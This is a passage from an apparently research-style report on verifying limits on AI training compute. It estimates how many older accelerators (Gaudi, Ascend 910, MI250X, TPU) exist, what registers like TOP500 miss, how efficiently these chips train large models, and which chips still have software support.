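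In 2024, Intel reported speed tests on its own cluster of 1,024 Gaudi 2 chips, or about 450 H100-equivalents. In September 2023, it had announced a planned cluster of 4,000 Gaudi 2 chips, or about 1,750 H100-equivalents, with the start-up Stability AI as the main customer. An announcement is weaker evidence than a test result because a company can shrink or cancel a planned cluster without saying so.

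China is harder to assess. In July 2023 Intel launched a version of Gaudi 2 in Beijing for the Chinese market, with server makers including Inspur as partners. That October the United States issued export rules with a performance limit that the chip exceeded. Intel therefore had only a few months to sell it freely, and no public count exists of how many it delivered. A verifier should worry about any that did arrive, because they would be privately bought, able to move with their servers, and absent from public registers.

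### China's Ascend centres

The largest known cluster of first-generation Ascend 910 chips is Cloud Brain II, at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-backed research institute in Shenzhen. It has 4,096 chips and a stated speed of 1,000 petaflops (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) at 16-bit precision.

Many Chinese cities have also built AI computing centres with Huawei. CSET notes that the first-generation chip went into data centres affiliated with the Chinese government soon after its launch. These centres usually advertise petaflops instead of chips, but the conversion is

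chips = stated speed ÷ peak rate per chip

At Huawei's launch figure of 256 trillion FLOP/s per chip, a 100-petaflop centre would need (100 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (256 × 10¹²), or about 391 chips. With the fastest first-generation model, at 320 trillion, it would need 313. The table applies the same calculation to Cloud Brain II and to three centres with well-publicised 16-bit figures for their first phases.

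| Site | Opened | Stated petaflops (16-bit) | Chips at 256 trillion FLOP/s | Chips at 320 trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II, Shenzhen | 2020 | 1,000 | 3,906 | 3,125 |
| Wuhan | 2021 | 100 | 391 | 313 |
| Xi'an | 2021 | 300 | 1,172 | 938 |
| Chengdu | 2022 | 300 | 1,172 | 938 |
| **Total** | | **1,700** | **6,641** | **5,314** |

Cloud Brain II's public chip count is a check on both rates. The higher rate gives far too few chips. The lower rate, 256 trillion operations per second, gives 3,906 chips, about 5% too few, which is close enough to suggest that the 1,000 petaflops is a rounded figure for chips rated at that speed.

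Converting petaflops into a chip count adds uncertainty, and an inspector may not need the count. The four sites add up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents whichever Ascend model they use, because that figure compares their peak 16-bit speed with an H100's. The precision of the advertised speed matters much more than the chip model. If a centre advertised its 8-bit speed without saying so, it would have half as many Ascend chips as calculated.

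The total is certainly too low for China as a whole, because it leaves out the centres in Changsha, Chongqing and Guizhou, for which CSET gives no chip counts. Any longer list would also need to account for dates, since an expansion after late 2022 may contain the redesigned 910B even if the first phase contained the old chip.

The state has more direct control over these machines than over any other group of older accelerators. City governments own or sponsor many of the centres, Peng Cheng Laboratory answers to public authorities, and Huawei is a domestic supplier. No foreign company is involved that could refuse to cooperate or could report what the machines were doing. But the cities advertised the centres to attract local business, so their addresses are easy to find.

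### Retirement, failure and idle machines

A TOP500 listing doesn't show that a machine still runs. Setonix's owner submitted one speed measurement, which the compilers repeated in all eight editions from November 2022 to June 2026 while the machine's rank fell from 15 to 81. The evidence is better for the largest machines. In June 2026 AMD described LUMI as a cornerstone of European AI research. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that the ten fastest machines, including Frontier and HPC6, were the same in November 2026 as in June.

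Owners don't always switch off an old machine when they buy a better one. Eni's new HPC7 entered the June 2026 TOP500 list at No. 6, but TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) still shows HPC6 at No. 8. Frontier's planned successor at Oak Ridge, Discovery, is due for delivery in 2028. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, reports that Lux, a first machine from the same $1 billion deal between AMD and the Energy Department, is already at No. 14. The Finnish site that hosts LUMI is due to receive a new system, LUMI-AI. Frontier and LUMI together contain about 51,000 MI250X packages, and their owners don't seem to have announced where these will go.

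Frontier's cabinets could end up with a new owner. In 2024 the US government auctioned Cheyenne, a retired weather and climate supercomputer with about 8,000 ordinary processors, for roughly $480,000. Selling Frontier the same way would matter much more, because each cabinet holds 512 MI250X accelerator packages in 128 nodes, or about 200 H100-equivalents. Each cabinet uses 309 kilowatts, according to ATPESC, and needs liquid cooling and suitable network equipment, so it would be awkward to reuse in an ordinary server room. But a state could manage it, so a verifier would want to trace all 77 cabinets.

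It is harder to find out how many old chips have failed. The benchmark runs give a rough minimum for the number that worked on the day of the test. Frontier's listed run used 9,604 of its 9,856 nodes (97%), LUMI's used 98%, and HPC6's used 96%. These figures don't give a failure rate, because the unused nodes were not necessarily broken. Operators may keep some as spares, and HPC6 was new when Eni measured it.

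How many old chips keep working over longer periods depends heavily on repair. If, for illustration, 5% of chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 0.95⁶, or about 74%, would remain after six years. An owner with several old machines could keep more of them running by stripping one for parts. Repair matters most for the first-generation Ascend 910, because TSMC made no more compute dies for it after 2020. The example also suggests that a reserve would shrink slowly with age, so a verifier shouldn't discount old chips just because their maker has stopped producing them.

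Idle machines would be the easiest to divert, since nobody would lose access. Chinese news outlets reported in early 2025 that as much as 80% of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was unused. The reports covered all makes of chip and mainly concerned recent construction, so we can't infer from them how busy the older Ascend centres are, but they make it plausible that some of those centres have idle machines. Google's old TPUs, by contrast, have customers waiting.

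### What the registers miss

Owners decide whether to enter their machines in the TOP500. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exascale-class supercomputers but no longer took part in the list. Seven months later, TOP500 (2026) announced that a Chinese machine called LineShine had entered at No. 1, more than 20% faster than the next machine. It was the first Chinese system to lead the list since 2017, and TOP500 (2026) called it "previously unlisted". Meuer and colleagues give its installation year as 2025 and its power use as 42 megawatts. LineShine uses Chinese processors, not older accelerators, so it adds nothing to the count of older chips. But since its owner could keep such a fast machine off the list, the owner of a hall of old Ascend chips could do the same.

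Only some military machines appear on the TOP500 list. The American nuclear weapons laboratories enter some of theirs, including El Capitan, which is at No. 2. Intelligence agencies have no reason to enter their machines, and private companies have less and less reason to. The November 2026 list had the fewest new systems in its 33-year history. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centres taking up new hardware.

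Epoch AI estimates that AMD sold about 45,000 MI250X chips in 2024. HPC6, installed that year, accounts for 13,888 of them, and the extra nodes at Frontier for at most 1,792. That leaves around 29,000 chips, equivalent to more than 11,000 H100s, that don't match any machine counted here. Across Epoch's full range of sales estimates, the remainder runs from 9,000 to 52,000. Some of these chips may be in smaller listed machines, and Epoch's figure may be too high. Cloud companies may also have bought many of them. Epoch relies on analysts who attribute most of AMD's 2024 accelerator sales to Meta and Microsoft, although most of those accelerators were the newer MI300 type.

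The TOP500 also can't detect groups of chips near the size an agreement might limit. Forty-two MI250X packages, enough to exceed 16 H100-equivalents, fit in 11 nodes. Dardel scores 9.89 petaflops on the benchmark with 60 nodes, which suggests that 11 nodes would score about 1.8 petaflops, compared with 9.33 for the machine ranked 200th in June 2026.

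## Measured tests: how fast the chips train large models

Engineers usually measure utilisation, the share of peak rate that training achieves, with short tests. They choose a model, a number of chips and a batch size (how much data the machine processes before each update to the model), then time a few updates. In *Democratizing AI*, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025) ran ten batches at each setting on three supercomputers and averaged the last eight, because the first two included some warm-up.

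A real training run lasts for weeks. During that time chips fail and bad data spoils the model, so operators restart from a saved copy and lose the work done since. A ten-batch test includes none of these interruptions. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a study of Google's working TPUs, found that utilisation figures miss losses from sources such as data pipelines and job scheduling. A short test is therefore likely to overstate what the same software would achieve over a month, though better software may run faster on the same chip.

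### Stated speed and usable speed

A peak rate is a calculation, not a measurement. TechInsights describes a first-generation Ascend 910 with 32 cores, each containing 4,096 units that do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, at a billion cycles per second:

32 × 4,096 × 2 × 10⁹ ≈ 262 × 10¹² FLOP/s

That is close to the 256 trillion that Huawei stated at launch. The result depends on which units the maker counts. CSET compared the fastest first-generation model, at 320 trillion FLOP/s, with the fastest 910B, at 400 trillion. It found that 40 trillion of the difference came from a higher clock speed and 20 trillion from adding a second vector unit to each core. Vector units do the work between the large matrix multiplications. The other 20 trillion came from a change in counting, because Huawei included vector units in the 910B's peak rate but not in the older chip's.

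The old chip would reach 340 trillion if counted in the new way, or 85% of the 910B's rate instead of 80%. It may still fall short of 85% in practice, because CSET suspects that the chip's single vector unit was too slow to keep up with the matrix unit.

Singh and colleagues ran only large matrix multiplications on single chips to measure how much of the peak rate is usable. One of the MI250X's two GCDs reached 125 trillion FLOP/s, or 65% of its stated peak of 191.5 trillion. An Nvidia A100, the model before the H100, reached 90%. For the H100, they cite Nvidia's own result of 813 trillion, or 82%. By this measure, a whole MI250X is worth 0.31 of an H100, compared with 0.39 by peak rates.

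Utilisation figures also differ in which arithmetic they include. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. This adds about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. A team that counts all eight reports a higher utilisation for the same training speed. Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* multiplies such figures by 0.75 to remove the repeated work. The lower figure is the right one for estimating what a hidden reserve could train, because the rule for compute needed counts only six operations per parameter per token.

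### MLPerf times

The best-known speed tests are in MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The score is the time a system takes to train a model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. Entry is voluntary. In the "closed" division, all entrants train the same models, and for several years the main language model was a version of BERT with 340 million parameters. Google's PaLM has 540 billion, according to Kumar and Kasivajhula (2022) in *Cloud TPU v4 records fastest training times on five MLPerf 2.0 benchmarks*. At 16 bytes per parameter, the BERT model needs under 6 GB of memory, so every older accelerator could hold a whole copy. The test therefore shows little about how well a system trains a large model split across chips.

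Hi-Network's *Google uses MLPerf competition to showcase performance on gigantic version of BERT* (2021) reports that David Kanter, who directed MLCommons, defended small test models by arguing that a benchmark shouldn't bankrupt its entrants. MLCommons still added part of the training of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, to its tests in 2023. ResNet-50, the other model in the table, classifies images.

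| Chip | Number of chips | Year | Model | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v3 | 4,096 | 2020 | BERT | 0.39 |
| TPU v3 | 4,096 | 2020 | ResNet-50 | 0.48 |
| TPU v4 | 256 | 2020 | BERT | 1.82 |
| TPU v4 | 3,456 | 2022 | ResNet-50 | 0.230 |
| TPU v4 | 4,096 | 2022 | ResNet-50 | 0.191 |
| Gaudi 1 | 256 | 2021 | ResNet-50 | 3.4 |
| Gaudi 2 | 384 | June 2023 | GPT-3 (part) | 311 |
| Gaudi 2 | 384 | November 2023 | GPT-3 (part), 8-bit | 153.58 |
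| Gaudi 2 | 256 | November 2023 | GPT-3 (part), 8-bit | 223.75 |
| Gaudi 2 | 1,024 | 2024 | GPT-3 (part) | 66.9 |

The TPU v3 times come from *Exploring the Limits of Concurrency in ML Training on Google TPUs* (2020), in which Kumar, Wang and colleagues joined four pods into one machine. The BERT run took 23 seconds, but that score excludes more than 17 minutes of software setup. Very large batches also required extra computation. ResNet-50 needed 88 passes through its training images at the batch size that suited 4,096 chips, compared with 44 at one-sixteenth that size.

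VentureBeat's *Google claims its new TPUs are 2.7 times faster* gives the 2020 result for the TPU v4. The v3 machine used 1,597 chip-minutes (chips multiplied by minutes) on BERT, 3.4 times the v4 machine's 466. The v4's peak rate is only 2.2 times the v3's. Much of the remaining difference is probably because the v3 machine split the same small job across sixteen times as many chips. By 2022 Google was using full v4 pods, and AIwire (2022) lists their ResNet-50 times.

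Huawei's 2020 result came from training ResNet-50 on 512 Ascend 910 chips. TechInsights puts it at about 90% of the A100's score at the same cluster size and 32% ahead of a similar cluster of V100s, an older Nvidia chip. ServeTheHome compared it with a much smaller V100 system and found 56 times the performance from 64 times the chips, which makes each Ascend look slower than a V100. Both comparisons can be right, because V100s also run slower per chip in large clusters.

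The Ascend 910 has been tested on at least a small language model, BERT. In 2021 Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University worked on ResNet and BERT with 128, 256 and 1,024 of the chips, according to their statement in Russell (2021), *Latest MLPerf Results*, which gives no times. Intel entered eight first-generation Gaudi chips in MLPerf that year, running BERT and ResNet-50 with nearly unmodified software. Nvidia said the A100 was up to eight times as fast as the Gaudi per chip, while its peak rate is 5.2 times as high. Nvidia was a competitor choosing its best case, but the gap suggests that Gaudi 1 used less of its peak rate than the A100 did.

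AMD's MI100 and MI250X seem never to have appeared in any MLPerf Training test. Byrne's *MLPerf Benchmarks GPT Training Times* reports that only Nvidia and Intel entered the GPT-3 test when it began. Gaudi 2 thus appears to be the only one of the eight older accelerators with an MLPerf result on a model of that size. But a missing entry is poor evidence that a chip can't train large models, since the MI250X has trained far larger ones on Frontier in tests outside MLPerf.

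### What the Gaudi 2 times can show

Intel reported 95% scaling from 256 to 384 Gaudi 2 cards in the first GPT-3 round. StatNano (2023) put the H100 at 3.6 times Gaudi 2's speed per chip, though its peak 16-bit rate is only 2.3 times as high. Five months after that round, Intel switched Gaudi 2 to 8-bit arithmetic and more than halved its training time on 384 cards. That would cut the H100's per-chip lead to about 1.8 times, based on the earlier H100 result. Much of the H100's initial lead therefore probably came from number formats and software.

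AIwire (2024) reports Intel's result for 1,024 chips. The test ran 3.3 times faster than on 256 chips, or 84% of the ideal fourfold gain, although Intel may have improved its software between the two tests.

These times don't convert directly into utilisation. Intel calls the test a representative 1% slice of GPT-3, but it must involve less than 1% of the arithmetic used to train the full model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, so 1% of that training would take 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁹), or 3.15 × 10²¹ FLOP. Even at their full 16-bit peak rate, 384 Gaudi 2 cards would deliver only 3.10 × 10²¹ FLOP in 311 minutes, so a full 1% would imply utilisation above 100%.

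A table of Intel's own speed tests lists a throughput of 43,332 for training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 Gaudi 2 cards with 8-bit arithmetic. If that is in tokens per second, the usual unit, each card did about 284 trillion useful operations per second, or 33% of its 8-bit peak rate.

### Google's large-model tests

Google also found small test models unrepresentative. In 2021 it entered two larger models in MLPerf's "open" division, where entrants choose their own models. It trained one with 480 billion parameters on 2,048 TPU v4 chips and one with 200 billion on 1,024. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Releases Cloud TPU v4 Pods Benchmarks For Large Model Training* gives times of about 55 and 40 hours, much longer than most speed tests. Hi-Network, however, gives 19 hours for the larger model. Google reported 63% utilisation for both, counting repeated arithmetic. Excluding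 that arithmetic, the figure would be about 47%.

Google tested models with 18 billion to 1 trillion parameters on groups of 64 to 2,048 TPU v4 chips and measured utilisation of 44 to 56%, not counting repeated arithmetic. It used synthetic text on its internal machines and did not train the models to completion. Jouppi and Swing report that Google's own workloads, except recommendation models, sped up almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to 3,072. No outside laboratory has the same access to whole pods, so these results depend on Google's own reporting, but its completed PaLM training run, which reached 46% utilisation, supports them.

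### A trillion parameters on Frontier

The evidence for the MI250X comes from its users. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) adapted Megatron-DeepSpeed, a widely used training program, to run on Frontier. The program was written for Nvidia chips and CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. The Oak Ridge team converted the CUDA code with an AMD tool. Some components normally compile during a run, but this failed on AMD's software, so the team compiled them in advance. It also worked with AMD on replacements for Nvidia libraries and wrote a new launch script. One of the adapted libraries, FlashAttention, raised speed by up to 30%.

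By the team's count a model needs at least 14 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion parameters take up 14 terabytes. At 64 GB per GCD, one copy would fill 219 GCDs before leaving any room for intermediate results. The team used 512 GCDs per copy and divided the work in three ways:

- **Tensor parallelism** splits the matrices within each layer, here across eight GCDs. The GCDs must combine their partial results after every layer, so the team kept each group of eight inside one node, where the links are fastest.
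- **Pipeline parallelism** gives successive layers to different groups. The model's 128 layers formed 64 stages of two layers each, and the batch passed through them in small pieces, as on an assembly line.
- **Data parallelism** runs several copies of the whole model on different text and combines what they learn after each batch.

Some stages of a pipeline are idle while it fills and empties. With p stages and m pieces in a batch, the idle time is roughly (p − 1)/m of the working time. The team used 64 stages and 1,600 pieces per copy, which gives 63/1,600, or about 4%. With 128 pieces it would be 49%.

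Dash and colleagues reached 38.4% of peak on a model with 22 billion parameters, 36.1% on one with 175 billion and 32.0% on the trillion-parameter model, which they ran for ten batches. Their largest test used 3,072 GCDs, each half a package, which they call "MI250X GPUs" but identify as GCDs in a footnote. That is 1,536 packages, or about 590 H100-equivalents, 37 times Scher and colleagues' limit of 16. Speed per GCD held steady from 1,024 to 3,072 GCDs when the team increased the batch size in proportion.

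Batch size can't increase indefinitely, because very large batches can make training unstable. Six copies at 1,600 sequences each make a batch of about 20 million tokens, while the largest batch the team knew of for training an open model was 16 million. Ten updates are too few to show whether a trillion-parameter model would keep learning with a 20-million-token batch. When the team held the batch at about 8,000 sequences, or 16 million tokens, efficiency was still 87% at 3,072 GCDs, so the safer batch size slows training only a little.

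### From 512 to 32,768 GCDs

Singh and colleagues ran tests at ten times the scale with their own program, AxoNN. It arranges GCDs in a three-dimensional grid and splits each matrix multiplication across the grid, then adds data parallelism as a fourth dimension. It estimates communication times to choose a good arrangement, and sends data while the chips are still calculating.

The researchers increased the model size with the number of GCDs, from 5 billion parameters on 512 GCDs to 320 billion on 32,768. Utilisation fell slowly at first, from 41.1% at 512 GCDs to 36.3% at 8,192, then faster, to 32.4% at 16,384 and 22.0% at 32,768. The last doubling of GCDs raised total speed by only 35%. Each package contains two GCDs, so the largest test used 16,384 packages, about two-fifths of Frontier.

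The percentages appear to include repeated arithmetic, because Singh and colleagues recalculated intermediate results to save memory and used a standard formula that counts those recalculations. Their forecast that 8,192 GCDs would train an 80-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens in 25.5 days is consistent with this. That job takes 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule, which implies a utilisation of about 28%, close to the 27% (0.75 × 36.3%) expected without the repeated arithmetic. On the same basis, the 22% at full size would be about 16.5%.

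Dash and colleagues also recalculated intermediate results, but they report that counting this extra work made little difference. That is hard to reconcile with the one-third more arithmetic that recalculation usually adds, so their 32% could be anywhere from 24 to 32% when only useful arithmetic is counted.

Newer chips also run far below their peak speed at large scale. With AxoNN, 6,144 H100s on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer, reached 23.4% of peak and 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, compared with 1.38 × 10¹⁸ for the 16,384 MI250X packages. Each MI250X ran at 0.36 times the speed of an H100, close to the 0.39 ratio of their peak rates. The H100-equivalent is therefore a fair guide to the MI250X's relative training speed, even on very large machines.

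### Why utilisation falls as machines grow

Chips that hold copies of a model have to add up their results after each batch. A common method passes data around a ring, and the time it takes is roughly

time = 2 × (G − 1)/G × data ÷ bandwidth

where G is the number of chips in the ring and "data" is the amount each one has to combine. With two chips the fraction (G − 1)/G is one half, and with a thousand it is almost one. So the communication time soon stops changing, while each chip's share of the calculation keeps shrinking if the batch stays the same size. Kumar and colleagues saw this on the TPU v3. At 4,096 chips, communication took up 22% of each step for ResNet-50 and 27.3% for BERT.

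Higher bandwidth between chips reduces the loss. On Frontier, two GCDs in the same package can exchange 200 GB per second in each direction, GCDs in different packages on the same node about half that, and GCDs on different nodes 25 GB. Combining 10 GB in a large ring takes at least 0.8 seconds at 25 GB per second and 0.1 seconds at 200 GB per second. Google says its TPU v4 network has ten times the bandwidth per chip of typical GPU systems at scale, which helps explain the steady results on its pods. A state that took TPUs out of a pod and connected them with ordinary cables would probably lose much of that advantage.

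Chips with less memory need more communication because the model has to be split across more of them. A trillion-parameter model that needs at least 219 GCDs would need at least 438 chips with 32 GB each, the capacity of a TPU v4 or a first-generation Ascend. Limited memory also restricts the available training settings. Many of Dash and colleagues' trial runs on a 175-billion-parameter model failed because they ran out of memory.

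Poor software can slow training as much as a poor network. In AxoNN's test model with 320 billion parameters, one type of matrix multiplication ran at 6% of peak because AMD's library handled that arrangement of the data badly. Singh and colleagues had the program time three arrangements and choose the fastest, which cut calculation time per batch from 30.1 to 13.2 seconds. A less skilled team with the same chips might have missed the problem.

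On Frontier, scaling losses become severe only above 8,192 GCDs (4,096 packages), or about 1,600 H100-equivalents, which is 100 times the limit of 16. Smaller groups keep most of their efficiency, so an inspector can't count on scaling losses to make a hidden reserve harmless.

### Utilisation by chip

The last table separates the figures that testers reported from estimates that exclude repeated arithmetic, which are the ones to use when calculating what a stock of chips could train. The TPU v3 row is a completed run, Google's Gopher, because no short test gives a comparable figure for a large model on that chip. The Ascend estimate uses Huawei's speeds in MindSpore's *Model Training*, which lists 2,115 images per second on one chip and 32,768 on sixteen. Training ResNet-50 takes roughly 25 billion operations per image, so both speeds are about 20% of the peak of 256 trillion operations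 per second per chip. Image models use these chips differently from language models, so the percentage could be quite different for a large language model.

All the TPU, Gaudi and Ascend entries come from the chips' makers, while the MI250X entries come from Oak Ridge and university researchers. The MI100, Gaudi 1 and TPU v2 have no comparable large-model result.

| Chip | Chips tested | Model | Reported utilisation | Excluding repeated arithmetic | Tester or source | Maker's own? |
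|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v3 | 4,096 | Language, 280 billion parameters (completed run) | 32% | 32% | Google | Yes |
| TPU v4 | 64 to 2,048 | Language, 18 billion to 1 trillion | 44–56% | 44–56% | Google | Yes |
| TPU v4 | 1,024 and 2,048 | Language, 200 and 480 billion | 63% | about 47% | Analytics India Magazine | Yes |
| MI250X | up to 1,536 packages (3,072 GCDs) | Language, 1 trillion | 32.0% | 24–32% | Dash and colleagues | No |
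| MI250X | 256 packages (512 GCDs) | Language, 5 billion | 41.1% | about 31% | Singh and colleagues | No |
| MI250X | 4,096 packages (8,192 GCDs) | Language, 80 billion | 36.3% | about 27% | Singh and colleagues | No |
| MI250X | 16,384 packages (32,768 GCDs) | Language, 320 billion | 22.0% | about 16.5% | Singh and colleagues | No |
| Gaudi 2 | 64 | Language, 70 billion (8-bit) | – | about 33% of 8-bit peak | calculated from Intel | Yes |
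| Ascend 910, first generation | 1 to 16 | Image, ResNet-50 | – | about 20% | calculated from MindSpore | Yes |

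## Vendor and developer documents: which software still supports the chips

The speeds measured on Frontier and on Google's pods depended on particular software versions, some now several years old. To match those speeds, an owner needs either software that the maker still updates or a working copy of an old version. Release notes and support tables show which chips a maker still covers. They are weaker evidence of how well a chip trains models, because a maker can keep a chip on the list long after it has stopped optimizing its software for that chip.

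### One training step, layer by layer

A software stack is the set of programs between a developer's model and the chip. Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025), in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*, describe the one they used on AMD's MI300X, a successor to the MI250X. A training step passes through it roughly like this:

1. The developer writes the model in a framework, here PyTorch. A training program on top of it, adapted from Megatron-LM, decides which chip works on which part of the model and text.
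2. The framework breaks each layer into basic operations, mostly multiplications of large matrices, and passes them to a library. AMD has two libraries for this, rocBLAS and hipBLASLt.
3. The library picks a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip itself. Programmers write kernels in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, or assemble them from a set of parts called Composable Kernel. A compiler translates them for one chip design.
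4. The runtime reserves memory and queues the kernels. The driver, which is part of the operating system, sends them to the chip, and firmware on the card controls the hardware.
5. When the chips have worked out how each parameter should change, a communication library called RCCL combines their results over the network. The program then updates the parameters and starts the next step.

The other chipmakers have similar software layers under different names. Google's XLA compiler handles more of the work at once by compiling a whole training step, including the communication between chips, into one program.

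| Layer | Google | AMD | Intel | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | JAX, PyTorch | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch | MindSpore, PyTorch with an adapter |
| Compiler and kernels | XLA, Pallas | HIP, rocBLAS, Composable Kernel | SynapseAI | CANN |
| Communication | XLA | RCCL | HCCL | HCCL (a different library) |
| Runtime | libtpu | ROCm runtime | SynapseAI | CANN |

Much of the software stack is specific to one chip. Anthony and colleagues timed AMD's matrix routines at many sizes and saved the fastest one for each size in a lookup table. They found that the MI300X needs about 200 billion operations per matrix multiplication to reach its top speed. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK operations, so two square matrices would have to be about 4,600 numbers wide. Someone would have to repeat this tuning for an MI250X.

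When a maker stops maintaining one layer of the software, a working machine keeps running, but changing another part can cause problems. A new version of Linux may not work with the old driver, so the owner has to stay on an old version without security fixes. A replacement card may have firmware that doesn't match the driver. If the compiler no longer produces code for the chip, new versions of the framework won't run on it. If the communication library fails, the chips can't train one model together.

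JAX, Google's open-source framework, is an example of how quickly the upper layers change. According to its *Change log*, the August 2026 version stopped loading exported programs made before 15 January 2026. Custom kernels for TPUs, which developers write in a JAX extension called Pallas, also need regular editing. According to the *Pallas Changelog*, the developers renamed a group of compiler settings in version 0.7.0 and removed the old name in 0.8.1, so kernels that used it no longer ran. An owner who never updates the software avoids these problems.

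### What a missing kernel costs

An old chip can also lack kernels for methods that became common after its launch. The framework can usually build the same layer from simpler operations, but the result runs more slowly and uses more memory. The kernels that matter most for current language models are those for fast attention and mixture-of-experts layers.

Attention relates every token in a text to the others. The simple method stores a score for each pair of tokens in each attention head (one of several parallel copies of the calculation):

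memory per layer = tokens² × heads × 2 bytes

With 32 heads, the attention scores for a text of 4,096 tokens take about 1.1 GB per layer. For a text of 32,768 tokens they take 69 GB, more than twice the memory of a first-generation Ascend 910. Fast attention kernels process the scores in small blocks and never store them all. Without such a kernel, an owner would have to train mainly on short texts or split each text's scores across several chips.

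The loss of speed is smaller. FlashAttention, the best-known of these kernels, made training on Frontier up to 30% faster, so going without it would reduce speed by at most 23% (1 − 1/1.3) in similar training.

The small networks inside a mixture-of-experts layer, called experts, receive uneven numbers of tokens. New kernels handle these uneven groups directly, while the older method gives every expert a fixed number of places for tokens. If there are 25% more places than tokens, a fifth of the places stay empty and the chip wastes a fifth of the layer's arithmetic. Despite this waste, Google trained large mixture-of-experts models on the TPU v3 in 2020.

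### Google: supported, but only by Google

By August 2026, nine years after launching the TPU v2, Google had not set a date for retiring it. Google Cloud's *TPU v2* page lists "End date not yet set" for every group size from 4 to 256 chips. Up to June 2026, Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes* had not announced the retirement of the v2, v3 or v4.

Customers have few places to rent the older chips. Google Cloud's *TPU regions and zones* lists a single American zone for the v4. Google offers v3 chips in groups of more than four only in the Netherlands, where the largest group is a full pod. Google also seems to put less work into the older chips' software. *TPU software versions* lists a separate system image for each newer chip but a general one for "v4 and older". When Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, announced optimised images for TPUs in 2026, it named only the v5e and later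 chips.

When Google retires a rented chip, customers lose all access to it. Google Cloud has announced that from 1 August 2027 nobody will be able to start or access a cloud machine with Nvidia's T4, a chip from 2018. Google could still run retired TPUs internally, where they would be easier to hide because no outside customers would be using them.

JAX and the general parts of XLA are open source, but libtpu, which contains the TPU-specific code, is closed. Google Cloud's *OS and Docker images* explains that Google builds each libtpu for a particular version of JAX and that mixing versions may cause errors. A government that seized TPUs could keep running a matching pair of JAX and libtpu versions but couldn't make a new pair.

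The new owner might also lose the pod's network. Google Cloud describes large groups of TPU v4 chips as cubes of 64 joined by links that software can rearrange. For some groups, a better arrangement raises the capacity between the two halves of the network by about 70%. Without Google's control software, the new owner might have only separate cubes. Each cube amounts to about 18 H100-equivalents, just above Scher and colleagues' limit of 16.

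Slides from llmsystem, a university course on language-model systems, describe present-day TPU kernels written in Pallas for fast attention and for experts with uneven numbers of tokens. These kernels probably run on the v4 but are less certain to run on the v2 and v3.

### AMD: old chips on the current list

AMD still supports the MI100 and the MI250X in ROCm, its software stack. The *ROCm 10.2.0 compatibility matrix* (2026) lists the MI100 and the MI200 series, which includes the MI250X. AMD released this version in November 2026, six years after the MI100. AMD marks the older MI50 and MI25 as unsupported.

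A single compatibility table can mislead readers about which chips AMD still supports. AMD's *ROCm 7.10.0 compatibility matrix*, for a preview version from December 2025, left out the MI100, but the *ROCm 7.12.0 compatibility matrix* included it again. AMD was moving to a new build system and said that later previews would cover more hardware, so the gap was probably temporary from the start.

AMD can support these chips without continuing to improve their software. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026) describe several new matrix functions for the MI300 and MI350 series but not for the older chips. One of them, multiplication of complex numbers, is useful in science but not for ordinary language models. If the older chips increasingly lacked functions that do matter for language models, the MI250X would slowly become harder to use with new training code.

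AMD's stack is the most open of the four. EESSI, a European project that distributes scientific software, links to public source code for the driver, runtime, compiler and HIP. Skilled users could therefore keep building ROCm for a chip after AMD dropped it, and AMD already directs owners of unlisted chips to builds enabled by its user community. The firmware is an exception, since AMD supplies it in finished form through server makers. AMD has a good reason to keep supporting the MI250X for now, because the Frontier supercomputer still runs on it.

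The Oak Ridge team showed that fast attention works on the MI250X. It is less clear whether current versions run on the MI100. Both chips can run mixture-of-experts layers built from ordinary PyTorch operations, though Anthony and colleagues did their tuning for such a model on the newer MI300X.

### Intel and Huawei: less certain support

Intel's current plans for Gaudi 1 and 2 are unclear, but after its Gaudi write-offs in 2025 it has less commercial reason to maintain software for these two oldest models. Its driver for both chips is open source and part of Linux, and users can write small kernels of their own. But the graph compiler, which arranges a whole model on the chip, has been closed source. Intel made fast attention and mixture-of-experts operations for Gaudi 2, but Gaudi 1 may lack them.

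Huawei published the source code of its framework, MindSpore, in 2020 and also publishes its PyTorch adapter. In August 2025 it said it would open-source CANN, the software layer beneath both. Epoch AI dates CANN's first release to 2018 and considers it still years behind CUDA.

It is unclear whether the 2026 versions of CANN, MindSpore and the adapter still support the first-generation Ascend 910 or only the 910B and later chips. The adapter's fast attention operation appears to need a 910B or newer. A kernel that splits its work between the 910B's two vector units per core needs rewriting for the first-generation chip, which has one per core.

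| Chip | Maker's support in 2026 | Source code | Maintenance without the maker | Fast attention | Mixture-of-experts layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2, v3 | Yes | Open framework, closed libtpu | Old versions only | Uncertain | Yes, at least by the older method |
| TPU v4 | Yes | Open framework, closed libtpu | Old versions only | Probably | Probably |
| MI100 | Yes | Open except firmware | Possible | Uncertain | From ordinary operations |
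| MI250X | Yes | Open except firmware | Possible | Yes | From ordinary operations |
| Gaudi 1 | Unclear | Open driver, closed compiler | Old versions and small kernels | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Gaudi 2 | Unclear | Open driver, closed compiler | Old versions and small kernels | Yes | Yes |
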